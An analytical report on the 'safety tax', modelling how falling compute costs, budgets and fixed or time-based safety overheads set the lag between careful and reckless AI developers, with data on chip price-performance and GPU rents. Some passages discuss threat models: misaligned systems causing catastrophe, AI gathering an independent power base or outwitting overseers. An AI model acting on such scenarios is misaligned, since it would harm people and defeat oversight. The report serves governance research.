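In some competitions, only rank counts. If a contract goes to whoever has the best model, the frontier developer can win it every time with a tiny advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers this kind of competition and concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. Efficiency gains that everyone shares leave a tenfold difference in compute unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues would agree with that, but they claim that the same tenfold difference gives a smaller advantage over time.

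### A growing lag in years

How long a small developer has to wait can be calculated from the growth factors assumed in the 2025 paper, but not from loss differences. Neither paper includes this calculation, which is this report's own arithmetic and not a published result.

Suppose the frontier developer reaches some level of performance after s years. Its effective compute is then 14.0ˢ times what it started with. The fixed-budget developer reaches the same level after t years, when its own effective compute has grown by as much:

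3.92ᵗ = 14.0ˢ

t = s · ln(14.0) / ln(3.92) = 1.93s

t − s = 0.93s.

The frontier developer's budget grows 3.57-fold a year, while the cost of a fixed capability falls 3.92-fold. Costs therefore take ln(3.57) / ln(3.92), or about 0.93, years to fall enough to cancel one year of budget growth. Each year of progress at the frontier adds that much to the fixed-budget developer's wait for the newest abilities. The fixed-budget developer matches the frontier developer's first-year achievements 0.93 years later and its tenth-year achievements 9.3 years later.

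| Years since both spent $1,000 | Frontier budget | Difference in loss | Wait until $1,000 buys the frontier's current performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 3.1 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 14.0 years |

(Looking backwards from a given date produces a smaller number. After ten years, the fixed-budget developer's model matches the frontier of 4.8 years earlier, and this lag grows by 0.48 years per year. It describes the same two curves.)

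The time gap between two developers can grow while the performance gap shrinks, because the curve flattens. They are like two hikers climbing a hill that levels off towards a plateau. The slower hiker falls further behind every hour, but once the path is nearly flat, the two are at almost the same height. The distance between them along the path corresponds to the lag in years, and the difference in height corresponds to the difference in loss.

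The lag can't grow at this rate indefinitely, because the frontier budget would pass $100 trillion after twenty years. Once frontier spending levels off, the ratio between the two budgets stays fixed, and so does the lag. If frontier spending had stopped growing after year five, the $1,000 developer would have reached every later capability 4.7 years after the frontier developer.

The same reasoning applies to a careful and a reckless developer with equal budgets. If k is 2, the careful developer trains with half the effective compute, and at these rates of progress its safety gap stays at about six months. Its reducible loss is always 11% higher than the reckless developer's, since 2^0.155 is 1.11, but the absolute difference shrinks as both losses fall. With $1,000 budgets, precautions add 0.10 to the loss at the start and 0.01 ten years later. This is a reason to think the overhead could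 become less important even though the careful developer remains just as many months behind, but it applies only where a bounded measure captures what people care about.

### Dangerous capabilities with a fixed threshold

Some harms depend on whether a model can do a particular task at all. Fogelson and colleagues list reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Once a model crosses such a threshold, further improvement may add little to the danger. The relevant gap between developers is therefore the number of years between their crossing dates, and the difference in loss is almost irrelevant.

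In the model, the frontier developer reaches a certain capability in 2026, nine years after $1,000 was a frontier budget. A developer with $1,000 reaches it 8.4 years later. A developer with $1 million, which was a frontier budget until 2022, reaches it 3.3 years after the frontier developer. If the frontier developer is careful and k is 2, its precautions delay it by about three months and shorten its lead by the same amount. The growth factors behind the meek-models argument therefore support Pilz and colleagues on timing, because the critical period lengthens for as long as frontier spending keeps growing.

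But the period still ends. Fogelson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about export controls on chips. If the restricted country still makes some progress in hardware and algorithms, the controls delay a threshold capability but don't prevent it.

Gundlach and colleagues call roughly the same period a "governance window", and they too see it as time for trusted developers to work out safety procedures. A safe organisation that invests very heavily could lengthen the window by reaching new capabilities sooner. They also warn that a small group could use this period to accumulate power.

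Gundlach and colleagues doubt that rules based on training compute will still work once small budgets catch up. The European Union, for instance, focuses on models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In the researchers' model, after a little over eight years, a $1,000 training run matches what 10²⁵ FLOP would have achieved at the start, while using only about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A regulator looking for large training runs would miss it. The researchers suggest regulating data, algorithms or new research breakthroughs instead, or greatly expanding the capacity to monitor AI systems.

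Other dangers have no fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders. With these dangers, a frontier developer could keep its advantage and use it for defence.

The spread of threshold capabilities also changes how much one careful developer can achieve. Fogelson and colleagues point out that when many models are nearly equal, the outcome may depend on the average model, the best-aligned one or the worst-aligned one. If defences add up across well-behaved systems, wide access could make people safer. But if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, a careful leader's precautions don't protect anyone from the least careful developer who can afford to build one.

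### Where the model may fail

Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because they all learn to predict the same thing, human text. Predicting text requires a limited number of abilities, and larger models use their extra compute to learn rarer and rarer ones. Developers now also train models on synthetic data written by other models and by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Models trained in these ways can learn skills that are rare or absent in human writing. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument applies to such training.

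Later research does not settle whether small budgets catch up. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that a model solves as reinforcement-learning compute grows. A ceiling favours small budgets, but its height differs between training methods, so a small developer with a worse method may level off below the frontier. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only at far more compute than most developers with limited budgets can use. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute also fits well, and on that line the gap between the small developer and the frontier keeps growing. The line must eventually flatten, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but that could take a long time.

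Models with similar loss may also differ in ways that matter. Only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on elementary arithmetic, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic may have nearly the same average loss as one that hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in adversarial settings, where each side looks for situations that the other's model handles badly. In competitive games, a player whose compute grows exponentially faster may keep extending its lead, at least until both approach perfect play. Cyberattack and defence are adversarial in this way, so either side could be at a serious disadvantage even if their models differ little in loss.

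Both papers also assume that every developer benefits equally from new algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that training compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, which leaves limited room for secret methods. Among smaller models, though, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence on bounded measures needs only *some* shared progress, however slow. The long-run theorem would then still hold, but convergence would take longer. If algorithms improved for the fixed-budget developer at half the logarithmic rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume, and nothing changed at the frontier, the lag would grow by about 2.1 years per year instead of 0.93.

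## The view that safety does not cost a fixed multiple

Several researchers give reasons to doubt the assumption used so far, that k is the same for every system and developer and stays fixed as prices and budgets change. The overhead may depend on how hard developers compete and on what their systems can do. Part of it may be time that money can't shorten, or a sum that stays the same as compute gets cheaper. Under some of these assumptions, cheaper compute makes the gap longer.

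### Developers choose how much safety to buy

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat the overhead as a decision. Developers in their model race for a prize that only one of them can win. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that takes the prize away from everybody. If Xₚ is the compute a developer spends on performance and Xₛ the compute it spends on safety, then

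p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ).

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how well each responds to more compute. The exponent θ sets how much harder safety becomes to produce as performance rises. If θ is zero, a powerful system is as easy to make safe as a weak one. A developer's chance of winning is its p divided by the sum of all developers' p. Its s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance.

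Each developer picks the amounts that suit it best given what the others do. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve this in general with algebra, so they had a computer solve it for many combinations of values. Their claims are patterns that held in every case they tried, not theorems.

For identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. This is because a developer that multiplies both kinds of spending by c multiplies its safety odds by c^(α − θβ). In the case that Jensen and colleagues plot, α and β are both 0.5, so the turning point is θ = 1. Four times as much compute of each kind doubles the odds if θ is 0, leaves them unchanged if θ is 1, and halves them if θ is 2.

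In practice, developers would also change the split. The table below shows solutions to the paper's equations for two identical developers who both start at nine-to-one odds and lose only the prize if there is a disaster. The price of compute then falls by three quarters. Jensen and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from their model. The variable k is a developer's total compute divided by its performance compute.

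| θ | k before the price cut | k after | Chance of no disaster before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 81% | 85% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 81% | 76% |

When θ is 2, both developers spend a larger share on safety as compute gets cheaper, but disaster still becomes more likely. A rising overhead is therefore weak evidence that developers are becoming safer. The two developers also have the same overhead, so there is no safety gap between them, but a gap of zero can mean either that all developers are careful or that all are skipping the same precautions.

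The equations also show what a developer would have to pay to keep its safety odds constant as its systems improve. The ratio of safety compute to performance compute grows in proportion to Xₚ^(θβ/α − 1), so k stays fixed only if θ equals α/β exactly. Suppose k is 1.5 today and a later system uses 100 times as much performance compute, with α and β still at 0.5. If θ is 1.5, the later system needs 1,000 times as much safety compute and k rises to 6. If θ is 0.5, it needs only ten times as much and k falls to 1.05. With costs halving every year, the gap for the later system is 31 months in the first case and less than one month in the second. (These too are calculations from the equations, not published figures.)

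Nobody has measured θ for the dangers that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic study in which models trained to be harmless improved with size about as well as models trained to be helpful. This suggests that safety can keep pace with capability as models grow, at least for teaching a chatbot to refuse bad requests, but it provides little evidence about controlling a system that can outwit its overseers.

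### Who should get the cheap compute

Governments and cloud companies can also make compute cheaper for only one developer. In the model, a large enough discount makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can put its cheap compute into safety, though a small discount can make disaster more likely. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer who wants a more powerful system for its own sake would keep spending on performance even without rivals.

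For moderate discounts, the best recipient depends on θ. In one of the paper's examples, one developer is twice as productive at performance as the other, and a discount halves the price of compute. If θ is high, so that safety gets much harder as performance rises, it is better to help the leader, who then feels less pressure to cut corners. Helping the laggard would narrow the gap and make both less careful. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the laggard, who would take more risks if the leader pulled further ahead. At the highest values of θ, it is best to give neither developer a discount.

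In the model, helping whichever developer takes safety most seriously often backfires. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety takes a lot of resources to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety takes almost none, the discount should go to the safety-conscious developer. When their beliefs are closer, it is unclear who should get the discount, because the rival may take more risks to catch up. If the two differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one, because the more worried one will sacrifice less safety to keep pace.

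These results partly support the view that rich, careful leaders can afford to be safe, but only when their advantage is overwhelming. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety can be especially poor when one developer is only slightly ahead, since the others may trade safety for a chance to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much closer in computing capacity, look more like the second case.

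People behaved similarly in a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The game is much simpler than the decisions a company faces, but the experiment shows that position in a race can affect people's choices, apart from their general willingness to take risks.

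Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI goes wrong, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The provider then recovers part of the overhead through higher prices. But the model covers lower-impact errors, and a customer has much less reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

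Jensen and colleagues doubt that changing the price of compute is an especially promising way to improve safety. They think a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount directly reduces the gap. If k is 1.5, a careful developer who gets a third off the whole bill pays the same as a reckless one.

### The overhead depends on what the system can do

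Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* uses one framework to describe both the hope of "solving" alignment, after which the safety work would end, and the idea of a safety tax that continues forever. Let C be the total investment in a technology's capability, and let S be the total investment in safety needed to avert the danger at that level of capability, both measured in dollars or researcher-months. The tax at that level is S/C, and k is 1 + S/C.

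Some problems are "once-and-done". After engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use the same solution in much larger buildings. For these problems, S stops rising while C continues to grow, so k falls towards 1. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each advance in the underlying technology creates new vulnerabilities. S therefore keeps rising, and k stays constant only if S and C grow in proportion. Most problems are a mixture. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still reduce efficiency slightly with each use.

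Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak somewhere in the middle of a technology's development. A weak technology needs few precautions, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because researchers have already found out how to make it safe. In between, developers have to pay for both the precautions and the research that discovers them. The tax could also have several peaks, or none if the safety research finished early.

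The peak level of the safety tax probably matters most for whether developers can agree to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles afterwards. Cotton-Barratt contrasts a tax that never exceeds 0.1% with one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability. If compute costs halve every year, the safety gap is about half a day with the first tax and ten years with the second.

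Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, because they would be dangerous while the general theory of making them safe was still unfinished. AI systems about as capable as people would find it hard to gather an independent base of power, or to run a secret research lab that rivals the leaders. Much stronger systems could do great harm, but by then researchers, helped by AI, should have worked out most of the theory.

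Uneven automation could raise the safety tax. AI may automate capability research before safety research, because it is easier to check whether a model solves more problems than whether it is trustworthy. Automation could also favour safety research, which would lower the tax, and Cotton-Barratt has limited confidence in the whole picture. The general argument that the tax peaks applies to many technologies, but the timing of the peak for AI is based on guesses about systems that nobody has built.

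If the safety overhead changes over time, past experience is a poor guide to future gaps. Suppose the cost multiple k is 1.1 for today's systems, 4 at the peak and 1.2 for mature systems. If compute costs halve every year, the gaps are 1.7 months, 24 months and 3 months. If each step in capability also doubles the cost of the unsafe build, a reckless developer takes two more steps while the careful one waits to afford the system at the peak.

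*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes that developers reserve costly precautions for the most dangerous tasks, which might lower the peak. If 1% of tasks cost 20 times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the average cost rises by only 19%. But someone has to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, and the saving applies to running a system, not training it, because a developer can't single out a dangerous 1% of a model to train safely.

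### The overhead is time

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, attributes the delay to extra code, extra testing and having to do some things in a slower way. A careful project has to build monitoring tools that a reckless project leaves out. People have to approve the AI's most important actions, and they work at human speed. When something strange happens, the team stops to find out why instead of patching the system until it runs again. Yudkowsky compares the work to launching a space probe, which needs extraordinary checking because nobody can correct it after launch.

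If these steps take a time D and can begin only when the careful developer has paid for the build, the gap becomes

T = ln(k)/g + D.

If k = 1.5 and D = 12 months, the gap is 26 months when costs halve every two years and 15.5 months when they halve every six months. The calendar time D makes up more than three quarters of the shorter gap, and falling prices cannot bring the gap below 12 months. The two delays overlap if the team can do some of the safety work on smaller models while it waits for the money. But as Cotton-Barratt points out, some safety work may make sense only once a system has reached a certain level of capability.

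Cheap compute might still help indirectly, by running AI systems that do the safety research. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects a lot from automated alignment research, but argues that the time available still matters even if AIs do nearly all of the work. Some steps have to follow others. Suppose a safety programme takes twelve months, with nine months of work that can be split among many researchers and three months of sequential steps. Ten times as many AI researchers would cut the total to 3.9 months, but no number of researchers could cut it below three.

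Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies the same reasoning to AI research in general, where such limits could slow or prevent an explosion of progress. Those limits would then slow the reckless developer too. Epoch AI also notes that AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, which might shorten even the steps that must happen in sequence.

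Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies safety work that depends mostly on time. In the paper's model, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge grows at a steady monthly rate, and each year of growth cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and a lab that quadruples the share of its compute it devotes to safety learns only 1.5 times as fast.

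Using a smaller share of compute for capability research doesn't delay a lab much in this model either. A lab that halves its share from 50% to 25% arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total compute keeps growing. Gan calculates that a common rule chosen to suit the labs jointly would extend the period to 69 months. These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates of real risk. Several of the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

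A careful lab can also do more safety work without delaying its capabilities, if it takes the compute from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts with a lab that gives half its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received, and the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% and every capability still arrives on time. In that case k is above 1 and the safety gap is zero. But the lab would lose some revenue, which could delay its next system.

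Safety may also progress at a pace that no developer controls. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, pause or choose any speed in between, while a safety threshold rises steadily whatever they do. The threshold could stand for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm that wants to return to safety has to pause until the threshold catches up.

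Suppose firms start level with the threshold and race at top speed for two years. They then have to wait two years if safety advances at half their speed, or six years if it advances at a quarter. Cheaper compute that speeds up capability but not safety therefore lengthens the wait, whereas it would shorten the wait if safety cost a constant multiple.

Whether firms would accept such a wait depends on the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low enough, and that racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. In between, firms can either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have good reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if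 it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from how much time political will might allow for safety work. Strong international cooperation could provide ten years, and the US government one to three. A leading company acting alone might have a lead of two to nine months. If compute costs halve every year, a 12% safety overhead would use up a two-month lead and a 68% overhead would use up a nine-month lead, even before counting safety work that takes calendar time.

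### The overhead is a fixed sum

Some precautions cost the same however expensive the model is. A developer designing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons needs the same experts whether the model is cheap or expensive. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes the cost of such up-front research from the cost of applying a method to each system. Regulation could add to these fixed costs. Carlsmith thinks companies whose systems might endanger everyone should have to present safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

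If the unsafe build costs c and the precautions cost a fixed sum F, then

k = (c + F)/c = 1 + F/c.

If F is $10 million and the unsafe build costs $100 million, k is 1.1. If costs halve every year, the unsafe build costs $10 million after 3.3 years, and k rises to 2. When the unsafe build costs $1 million, k is 11, because the precautions still cost $10 million and now make up most of the total.

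The gap now depends on the developer's budget, B. The reckless developer builds when c falls to B, while the careful one has to wait until c falls to B − F. This gives

T = ln[B/(B − F)] / g.

The table assumes F = $10 million and costs that halve every year. Like the formula, it is arithmetic from these assumptions and not a published result.

| Budget | k when the unsafe build becomes affordable | Safety gap |
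|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.01 | 5 days |
| $100 million | 1.1 | 1.8 months |
| $20 million | 1.5 | 12 months |
| $12 million | 1.83 | 31 months |
| $10 million or less | 2 or more | never closes |

If k stayed at 1.5, the gap for the developer with $20 million would be seven months. It is twelve months here because k keeps rising while the developer waits. For a developer with $10 million or less, even free compute wouldn't help, since the precautions would use up the whole budget.

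A fixed sum therefore favours rich, careful leaders, for whom it is a small expense, and makes developers with small budgets more worrying. As compute gets cheaper, more of these developers can afford the unsafe build but will never be able to afford the safe one, so they can build only by being reckless.

That conclusion assumes that every developer pays F separately and that F never falls. If a leading developer publishes its tests and methods, others can adapt them for much less than F. Governments could also pay for the tests and methods. F may also fall as AI takes over some of the work. If F halves every two years while training costs halve every year, k rises from 1.1 to only 1.32 in the time it would take to reach 2 with a constant F. If F falls as fast as training costs, k doesn't rise at all.

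### Whether cheaper safety leads to more dangerous systems

This suggests that research to reduce the safety overhead would help. Economists' standard objection is risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. AI developers might likewise respond to better safety methods by building more capable systems than they would otherwise have dared to.

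In a simple model, more safety work can make catastrophe more likely because the developer responds by building a more capable AI. The developer chooses a level of capability C, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work that others have done. If the developer avoids catastrophe, it gets C plus v, the value it places on life without the AI. Its best choice is C = S − v whenever S is greater than v. With v = 1, the developer builds nothing dangerous if S is 1. If S is 2, it chooses C = 1 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. If S is 4, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%.

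But this happens only while the developer has more capability to gain. Suppose capability above C = 3 is useless to it. Then raising S from 4 to 12 leaves C at 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 47% to 78%. Similarly, early improvements in aircraft safety persuaded many more people to fly, but later ones made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

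Developers also can't compensate for better safety methods by speeding up if they are already moving as fast as their money allows. The objection will matter more if developers start holding back from systems they consider too dangerous. Even then, building a more capable system takes time, and the world is safer until they finish it.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes another way safety research can backfire. Cautious labs adopt more outside standards than reckless ones and test their models for longer before using them, so research that adds a new precaution can raise k for careful developers and leave it unchanged for reckless ones. The argument doesn't apply to research that reduces the overhead of an existing precaution, because that lowers k for careful developers.

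Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes it easier for competing firms to sustain restraint, because they can advance more quickly without taking risks. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race. In Gan's model of three racing labs, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety, instead of 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A common limit on the speed of capability research cuts it to 4%.

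## How fast computing hardware gets cheaper

Every view described so far depends on how fast the cost of a given system falls. That rate, g, is the sum of a hardware rate, h, and an algorithmic rate, a. The hardware rate is easier to measure because chips have published specifications and analysts can find out or estimate what buyers pay for them.

### What a dollar of chips buys

For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold and divided the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Using sales gives popular chips more weight than rarely sold ones, whereas a plain list of chips and prices would weight them equally. The data cover 24 chips from companies including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI measured performance by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers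 it processes, so a chip that runs twice as fast by using numbers half as long gets the same score.

By this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is 49% more performance per dollar each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That gives h = ln 1.49, or about 0.40, so the hardware cost of a fixed amount of compute halves every 21 months. If algorithms stood still and k were 1.5, the safety gap would last 12 months, or between 10 and 16 months across the interval. (Better algorithms shorten all the gaps in this section.)

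Price-performance improved unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, when most spending went to Nvidia's H100, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. The average rate can mislead because the length of a gap depends on how fast price-performance improves while the gap is open. At those two rates, with k at 1.5 and no algorithmic progress, a gap that opened in January 2023 would have lasted almost two years, while one that opened in mid-2024 would have lasted seven months.

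Over longer periods the spurts seem to even out. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful. Its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher, which is again a gain of 49% a year over nine years, though this compares only two chips.

Older estimates were lower. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or grew 32% a year, across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Gundlach and colleagues assumed 40%. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year up to 2025, while their hardware costs doubled each year. That implies performance per dollar grew only 25% a year, though both figures are rounded and describe whole machines. At 25%, the gap for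 a k of 1.5 is 22 months.

The 49% figure also has weaknesses. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets, but real workloads run slower by amounts that depend on software, memory and networking. Google and Amazon mostly didn't sell their chips, so Epoch AI had to price them at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin.

That last difference is also a real advantage for some developers. On paper, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If real workloads showed the same ratio, a company using its own chips could pay a safety overhead of 2.5 and spend no more on hardware than a reckless rival who buys from Nvidia. (This ignores what it costs to design a chip.)

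### A fixed yearly fall or a learning curve

Predicting how long future gaps will last requires projecting these costs forward. The simplest way is to assume that costs fall by the same percentage every year, which corresponds to a constant g in T = ln(k)/g. This is a general form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

The alternative ties costs to experience. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general, if X is cumulative production, Wright's law puts the unit cost at

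c = c₁ · X^(−w),

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

If cumulative production grows at a steady continuous rate m, then X is proportional to exp(mt), and the cost falls at the rate

h = w · m.

That is a fixed yearly fall, so the two methods give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at the same pace.

This makes Wright's law and Moore's law hard to tell apart in practice. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested them on the costs and production of 62 technologies. They made forecasts from each rule using only the data up to some past date, then checked them against later data. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because production had tended to grow exponentially.

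A good fit also doesn't prove that production causes the savings, because lower prices make people buy more, which would produce the same curve. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the government bought according to military need rather than price. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that depended only on time.

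For AI chips, the relevant product is computing capacity. On the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, the capacity sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. When sales grow steadily, cumulative output ends up growing at the same rate, so m is ln 2.5, or 0.92. Then

w = h/m = 0.40/0.92 = 0.435

and 2^(−0.435) is 0.74. Each doubling of cumulative output therefore goes with a 26% fall in cost. This figure, and the projections below that use it, are arithmetic from stated assumptions and not published results.

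The two inputs cover different periods. The price trend runs from 2023, when capacity sold grew roughly sixfold, to 2025, while the 2.5-fold growth figure runs from 2024 into 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is probably a better match for cumulative output during the price period. Using that estimate, the cost falls by 21% per doubling of cumulative output instead of 26%.

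If Wright's law is right, the length of the gap depends on sales:

T = ln(k) / (w · m).

The table uses the 26% figure and assumes that sales have settled into each rate of growth.

| Yearly growth in capacity sold | Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Gap if k = 1.5 | Gap if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 49% | 12 months | 21 months |
| 2-fold | 35% | 16 months | 28 months |
| 1.5-fold | 19% | 28 months | 47 months |
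| 1.2-fold | 8% | 61 months | 105 months |

If yearly sales stayed at today's level, each gap would be longer than the last. Closing a gap with k at 1.5 requires cumulative output to grow about 2.5-fold. That would take 20 months the first time and 51 months the second, because the second increase starts from a much larger total.

The wartime result suggests that the table may overstate the effect. If half of today's progress would continue regardless of sales, a slowdown to 1.5-fold growth would lengthen the gap from 12 months to 17, not 28.

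It is unclear whether sales are slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to *AI*, a newsletter post about the rental market (Parekh, 2026), JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. That is growth of 61% and then 43%. Computing power can grow faster than shipments because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined computing power of the TPUs it shipped doubled.

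Spending is the more serious constraint, because on a learning curve it counts twice. Capacity sold is spending multiplied by performance per dollar. When spending grows more slowly, buyers get less capacity, and the smaller output then slows the improvement in performance per dollar. If spending grows at a continuous rate s, then m = s + h. Combining this with h = w·m gives

h = w · s / (1 − w).

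Keeping h at 0.40 requires spending to grow by about 68% a year. Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price data grew by close to that, 63%, between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled in the three years after GPT-4's release, growing by nearly 60% a year. Capital spending is only a rough guide to spending on chips, because it also covers buildings and power equipment. If spending on chips kept growing at that pace, the gap for a k of 1.5 would settle at about 14 months. Epoch AI projects capital spending of more than $1 trillion in 2027, up at least 30% from $770 billion in 2026. If spending on chips grew by only 30% a year, price-performance would eventually improve by 22% a year and the gap would be 24 months.

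### Rents went up in 2026

Many developers rent their chips, and rents depend on demand. The rent of an H100 rose between October 2025 and March 2026, although in late 2025 most people in the business expected it to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour per chip in October and $2.35 in March, an increase of almost 40%.

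SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a longer record of prices. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks their answers against actual deals. The ranges below cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | H100 on a one-year contract, dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 |
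| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

By March 2026 the middle of the range was back where it had been in the second quarter of 2024.

A rise like this can more than double the gap. Suppose that k is 1.5 and that in October 2025 a careful developer had just enough money for the unsafe build at $1.70 an hour. To afford the safe build on the same budget, it needed the rent to fall to $1.13. By March the rent was $2.35. Even if compute per dollar then grew by the usual 49% a year, and algorithms did not improve, the developer would have waited 27 months in total, instead of the 12 implied by the trend. A reckless developer with the same budget could have signed a contract in October and started training. The rise would also have delayed any developer, careful or reckless, that had hoped to afford the unsafe build by spring.

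SemiAnalysis blames both demand and supply. Companies were running many more AI agents, especially for programming, and many people were generating images and video. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in a quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion. On the supply side, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters in response.

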